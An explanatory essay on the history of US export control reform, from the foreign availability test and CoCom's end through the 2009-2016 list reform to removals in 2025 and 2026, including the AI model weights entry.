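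This argument is much stronger for some items than for others. In the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the Allen panel judged that losing a few items did not generally pose significant risks, except for keystone equipment, because a few such machines can produce large quantities of other hardware. The panel also cited data suggesting that most of the benefit of controls came from a fairly narrow range of goods, such as advanced chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments.

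Even when taking an item off the list is risky, the risk doesn't justify controlling it forever. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that decontrolling a machine tool would help a rival build a weapon that costs $2 billion to counter. The expected cost of decontrol is $20 million. If the control costs the country $5 million a year and the tool will be obsolete in three years, keeping the control until then costs $15 million and is worth it. Keeping it for ten years costs $50 million, which is more than the expected cost of lifting it at the start.

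Most of the risk of lifting a control disappears if the rival can buy a similar machine from someone else, because the control is no longer keeping anything from them. Congress has tried since 1969 to make officials take this into account.

### The foreign availability test

The 1969 export law was the first to recommend that officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product from a source outside the controls. In 1977 Congress directed the president not to control products with foreign availability unless national security required it, and the 1979 act kept this rule. But the Commerce Department did not set up a division to study foreign availability until 1983.

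In the Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985, Congress turned the division into an office and ordered Commerce to write rules for its work. The president could still keep a control on national security grounds after Commerce found that a product was available abroad. But the government then had to negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to cut off the supply. It had at most 18 months to do this, and if it failed, the license requirement ended.

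The 1985 act also ended licensing for some simple goods going to CoCom countries. According to *The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, a law firm memo by McKenzie, it had a provision on freeing equipment with built-in microprocessors. Such microprocessors had helped delay the sale of the spectrometer whose exporter waited 910 days for a license.

To find that a product was available abroad, Commerce had to show four things:

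- The foreign product was of comparable quality.
- The Soviet bloc could actually get it.
- It was not of American origin, and so not under American controls.
- There was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs.

Analysts collected brochures, visited foreign factories and trade fairs, and asked intelligence agencies for information. They sent a draft to the Defense Department for comment. If Commerce then published a positive finding, American companies could sell the product to non-communist countries without a license. Sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait until the State Department won CoCom's agreement.

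GAO found in a 1988 audit that Commerce had begun 35 of these assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Two led to the removal of controls, on automatic saws for cutting chip wafers and on a type of infrared laser detector. In four, Commerce found that the product was not available abroad. In the other three, which concerned floppy disks and two types of spectrometer, Commerce decided that its existing rules did not require a license.

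Of the 35 assessments, 26 were unfinished and six ended in a finding one way or the other. Two of those six led to removals. Delay was a bigger problem than negative findings. Finished assessments took 16 months on average, compared with the 90 days intended under the law, and some of the unfinished ones had been open for as long as 47 months.

Part of the delay came from the Defense Department, which often disputed findings that a product was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that one was not. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish findings over Defense's objections. Commerce denied this. The two departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read its files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted copies.

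Taking wafer saws off the lists took a long time even after Commerce had decided to do it. Commerce published its finding in July 1986 and lifted controls on sales to non-communist countries six days later. CoCom's agreement took another eight months. American officials spent two of those months clearing the cables with instructions for the US delegation to begin.

Agreements within CoCom could also become narrower when officials wrote them into rules. In July 1984 CoCom's members agreed to stop controlling some simple products, including computers, that companies were already making and selling worldwide. The United States published its guidelines the following January. Their restrictions, for example on whether users could reprogram a computer, reduced the number of computers likely to qualify, according to a news story archived by Tech Insider.

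Congress tried again with the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which eliminated more licenses for trade within CoCom, called for a shorter list and strengthened the foreign availability test. It also punished the companies behind the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale. Wallerstein and Snyder doubted that such laws could bring about fundamental change if the executive branch didn't want it.

### The release of personal computers in 1989

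A year later, the Commerce Department used the test to overcome the Pentagon's opposition. On July 18, 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that companies could sell many desktop computers to non-communist countries without a license, and that he would ask CoCom to allow sales to the Soviet bloc. The machines included the Apple Macintosh Plus and computers compatible with the IBM AT, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989). Most of them used a processor that Intel introduced seven years earlier.

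The Defense Department had argued against the release throughout an 18-month review, and a formal change of policy would have needed its approval. Commerce avoided needing that approval by issuing a finding of foreign availability, which the commerce secretary could do alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989). Commerce had identified suppliers in 11 countries and had evidence that companies in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both in the Soviet bloc, were assembling such computers.

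Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day, saying the sales would give the bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess." Current and former Pentagon officials argued that the Soviet military could link the computers into large networks. One former official pointed out that American forces used the Apple II, an older and simpler machine, to plan nuclear targeting in Europe. That example is good evidence that cheap computers can have serious military uses, but it doesn't show that an American license requirement could keep them from Soviet planners. Cheney's case would have been stronger if foreign suppliers could provide only a few computers. Evidence of assembly in two countries doesn't settle whether supply was that limited, but suppliers in nine others make a shortage less likely.

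The White House supported Mosbacher. Improving relations with Moscow probably helped, since President Bush had just visited Poland and Hungary and promised more trade in high technology, as Physics Today reported. The United States had been the only CoCom member still opposed to these sales, and CoCom lifted its restrictions on August 15, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). The final American order added laptops, which the announcement had not included, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*.

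### The core list and the end of CoCom

In June 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, CoCom's members agreed to drop some 30 of the 116 categories on their industrial list and to replace the rest with a shorter "core list." Under the old procedure, a product stayed on the list unless every member agreed to remove it. The core list started empty, so a government that wanted to control a product had to argue for including it. The new list took effect in September 1991.

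The United States also tried to shorten its munitions list. In November 1990 President Bush ordered officials to remove, by June 1991, every item that CoCom treated as dual-use, unless removal would endanger significant national security interests. State and Defense agreed to transfer more than two dozen kinds of goods to Commerce, including certain Coast Guard vessels and explosives. But they wanted to keep others on the list, such as image intensifiers (used for night vision) and technical data for civilian navigation systems.

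Commerce argued that State and Defense had to prove that these transfers would harm security. State drafted a notice keeping the items on the munitions list, and Commerce refused to approve it. In March 1992 the departments compromised. The items moved to Commerce's control list, but Commerce had to add a new control that let State and Defense review export applications and recommend denial.

The departments could not settle a dispute over jet engines. The hottest parts of a civilian engine use much the same cooling methods and coatings as those of a fighter engine, so Defense wanted to treat all the know-how for making those parts as munitions. One major manufacturer proposed restricting only specific technologies in which the United States was ahead, and an Air Force expert thought the government could draw up such a list. Both State and Commerce claimed the right to license know-how for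 civilian engines. After State turned down one company, Commerce licensed it to send the same technology to the same places.

CoCom ended on March 31, 1994, because, according to Elwell, its members no longer wanted to bear the economic cost of the restrictions. They lost the power to veto one another's exports, but each continued to control exports of much the same goods nationally until the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its own lists in 1996.

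### Why license applications fell by almost 90 percent

The Commerce Department received 97,450 license applications in fiscal 1988. By the late 1990s it was processing 10,000 to 12,000 a year. Shorter lists explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it.

Changes in which destinations required a license could have had the same effect by themselves. In the 1986 sample of applications, 9.5 percent were for shipments to the Soviet bloc or China. If the government had stopped requiring licenses for everywhere else, applications would have fallen by about 90 percent without any items being removed from the list. The government didn't go that far, but the laws of 1985 and 1988 ended many license requirements for trade with allies, and the Soviet bloc then ceased to exist.

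Computers were another large part of the fall in applications, since one computer entry had accounted for almost half the value of individual licenses in 1985. In 1993 computer companies warned that Commerce would be flooded with applications if it didn't raise its thresholds before tens of thousands of new machines went on sale, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. The Clinton administration raised them. Raising a threshold frees products from control, as deleting an entry does, but it leaves the entry on the list. The Commerce list was therefore still long in 2000, when applications were low. Elwell put it at about 2,500 entries, apparently counting subentries.

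Most of the applications that Commerce stopped receiving were of a kind that had received little outside review. In fiscal 1988, Commerce sent the Defense Department 10,804 of its 97,450 applications, about as many as Commerce later handled in total. GAO found that Defense's advice had little influence on exports to non-communist countries. In 43 of 66 such cases, Commerce attached a ban on resale that only repeated existing rules or promises the buyer had already made. Ending licenses of this kind probably did little harm to security.

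Congress could not agree on a replacement for the 1979 act, which lapsed in 1994, and presidents kept its rules in force with emergency powers. A bill that would have loosened controls passed the House in 1996 but got no further than hearings in the Senate. A 1999 Senate bill that relied heavily on foreign availability also failed to become law. Some members wanted to relieve exporters and others wanted stronger controls, and the old system remained as long as neither group could pass a bill.

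### The reform of 2009 to 2016

President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed replacing the existing system with one licensing agency, one control list, one agency to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. Gates's support mattered because the Pentagon had blocked or delayed many earlier removals, and because critics could less easily accuse officials of being careless about security when the defense secretary had asked for the change.

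The aim was stricter control over fewer items. The White House often used brake pads as an example. Pads for the M1A1 tank were almost identical to pads for fire trucks, but the tank pads needed a State Department license for practically any country, while the fire truck pads could go almost anywhere without one. Reviewing brake pads took up time that officials could have spent on missile parts.

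Tank pads needed a license because much of the US Munitions List (USML) used general descriptions. It covered parts "specifically designed, modified, or adapted" for military use, however simple. The reformers wanted a "positive list," which identifies items by name or by measurable properties, such as range or power. An exporter can check a product against a positive list without knowing why its designers made it.

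As the reform began, GAO warned that the departments might struggle to agree on which items needed control. Teams led by the Defense Department rewrote the munitions list one category at a time, and officials eventually moved items from 15 categories to the Commerce list, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commercial satellites moved too, once Congress allowed it. The administration also planned to sort everything into three levels of sensitivity but postponed this, reportedly because it would have had to settle the level of every munitions item before publishing any new category. The single licensing agency would have required a new law, and the administration never made a specific proposal for one.

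### How "specially designed" works

Officials couldn't name every part of every tank and aircraft, so the new lists still cover some parts as a group if they are "specially designed" for a listed item. BIS published a two-step definition of that term in April 2013. The first step covers any part for use in a listed item, and anything whose development gave it the special properties that the list entry describes. The second step exempts parts that meet any of six exclusions.

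The table applies the definition to brake parts, assuming that no entry covers the fire truck.

| Part | Does an exclusion release it? | Specially designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pad identical to a fire truck pad already in production | Yes, because an unlisted vehicle uses an equivalent part | No |
| Pad that engineers developed for both vehicles from the start | Yes, because they knew it would also fit an unlisted vehicle | No |
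| Bolt made only for the tank's brakes | Yes, because the definition always releases ordinary fasteners | No |
| Pad with a new shape and material, made only for the tank | No | Yes |

Even brake pads made only for the tank now face few restrictions. The Commerce list includes them among the minor parts of military vehicles, which can be exported to most countries without a license.

The definition solves the brake pad problem, but it can be difficult to use. A company that says its engineers developed a part for both military and civilian vehicles has to know what they intended, perhaps many years ago. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who led much of the work, conceded in 2012 that the concept was "inherently difficult to apply in reality" and did not fit the goal of a truly positive list. The month before, BIS had asked the public whether it could list all such parts by name instead.

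### The 600 series

Most items that left the munitions list went into the "600 series" of the CCL. They still need a license for every country except Canada, unless an exception applies, and the general policy is to deny exports to countries under an arms embargo.

Exporters benefit mainly from easier terms for allies. Under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, an American company can ship many of these parts without a license to the governments of 36 countries, most of them NATO members or other close partners. The 25 percent rule also applies, except for embargoed countries, so a small American military part no longer brings a German manufacturer's whole vehicle under American control, as it did under the munitions rules.

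The reform increased the Commerce Department's workload because items moved from one list to the other often still needed a license. BIS reported in its fiscal 2017 budget request that the transfers had added to its licensing and enforcement burden. By fiscal 2023 it was processing nearly 38,000 applications a year, more than three times as many as in the late 1990s. Some of the increase came from newer controls on China and Russia and from the transfer of most ordinary firearms to Commerce in 2020.

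It is harder to say whether the government as a whole now issues fewer licenses. State's caseload should have fallen as Commerce's rose, and companies that use a license exception don't apply at all. When the reform began, National Security Adviser James Jones complained that no agency knew how many licenses the government granted or denied in total.

### Fears about enforcement

Critics worried, with some legal basis, that Commerce would supervise military goods less carefully than State had. In 1993 GAO had pointed out that State could revoke a munitions license at any time and for any reason, while Commerce's power to do so was less clear.

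The administration opened a center in 2012 to coordinate investigations by the enforcement agencies. In 2019, GAO found that the center still had no final procedures for working with the intelligence agencies. This was a weakness, but it doesn't show that more military parts were reaching the wrong buyers.

The firearms transfer provides more direct evidence. GAO reported in February 2025 that exports of the transferred guns rose 7 percent, from $960 million to $1.03 billion. Inflation alone could account for this small increase. But according to the report's summary, sales to foreign resellers rose greatly in regions where guns are at risk of falling into the wrong hands. This growth is more worrying than the total because resellers can pass guns on to buyers whom American officials never see. It is a good reason to watch resellers more closely, though it provides little evidence about the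 risk from aircraft bolts and brake pads.

### Etching machines and foreign availability

The foreign availability test remained in the regulations after the Cold War, but exporters seldom used it successfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page on the program links to notices from only one assessment, of machines that use plasma to etch patterns into chips.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
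| July 2014 | An association of equipment makers told BIS that Chinese factories could buy comparable machines made in China |
| September 2014 | BIS opened an assessment |
| February 2015 | BIS found that comparable machines were available in China |
| May 2015 | BIS let companies use an existing license exception for civilian buyers |
| December 2015 | The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed to delete the control |
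| September 2016 | BIS deleted it from the American list |

The evidence was unusually good. According to the notice in the Federal Register, BIS officials visited a Chinese company that made the machines and a Chinese chip factory that used one. Even so, the control stayed in place for 19 months after the finding, almost three times as long as BIS had taken to reach it. Most of that time was spent getting the other governments to agree and then writing the change into American rules. Meanwhile, the exception for civilian buyers gave exporters some relief.

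Older law limited such waiting. In the last years of CoCom, the United States had to act alone if the other members did not agree within four months, according to Tech Monitor. That rule protected exporters from endless negotiations, but it risked weakening the shared list, which could have encouraged other members to ignore controls they disliked.

Etching machines suited the foreign availability test because China made its own. The test is much harder to pass if the foreign supplier is in an allied country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* says that a product ordinarily doesn't count as available if it comes from a member of an international control regime that requires a license to export it. This is reasonable if the ally refuses most licenses, but if it usually approves them, American companies lose the sales and the buyer gets the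 product anyway. Even when a product is found to be available, the president can keep the controls on national security grounds, according to the eCFR.

Officials who worry about removing an item can restore the control on later sales if circumstances change, though they can't recover machines that companies have already shipped. In October 2023, BIS added more chipmaking equipment to 3B001, the entry that had covered the etching machines.

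### Controls that expire

The reform also created a type of control that expires unless officials act. BIS can put an unlisted item, typically a new technology, into a temporary series called 0Y521. After a year the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS has moved it to a regular entry or extended the control. BIS can normally extend the control twice, for a year each time, and only if the United States has asked the relevant international group to adopt it. The head of BIS must decide that any further extension serves national security or foreign policy.

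The control on software for analyzing satellite images expired in January 2023, so no one had to persuade every department that the software was harmless. Expiry dates suit technologies whose military value depends on a short lead, but not something like nuclear equipment, which may be dangerous for decades.

### What officials removed in 2025 and 2026

The clearest removal from the CCL in these two years was the entry for AI model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not rescind it and delete the entry until November 2026. The deletion therefore probably changed little in practice.

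Otherwise, officials loosened controls mainly by changing how they applied them. For example, they began reviewing exports of some AI chips to China case by case and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

In a 2025 review, GAO found that BIS had sometimes removed conditions from individual licenses without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials in the other departments thought removing the conditions without consultation increased the risk to national security. Some of the departments' conditions limited technology transfers to China or to countries that make aerospace parts for China.

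Changes like these can help exporters sooner than a deletion that needs the agreement of 42 governments. They are also easier to reverse, so a company that builds a factory to serve newly approved customers may find a few years later that it can no longer get a license.
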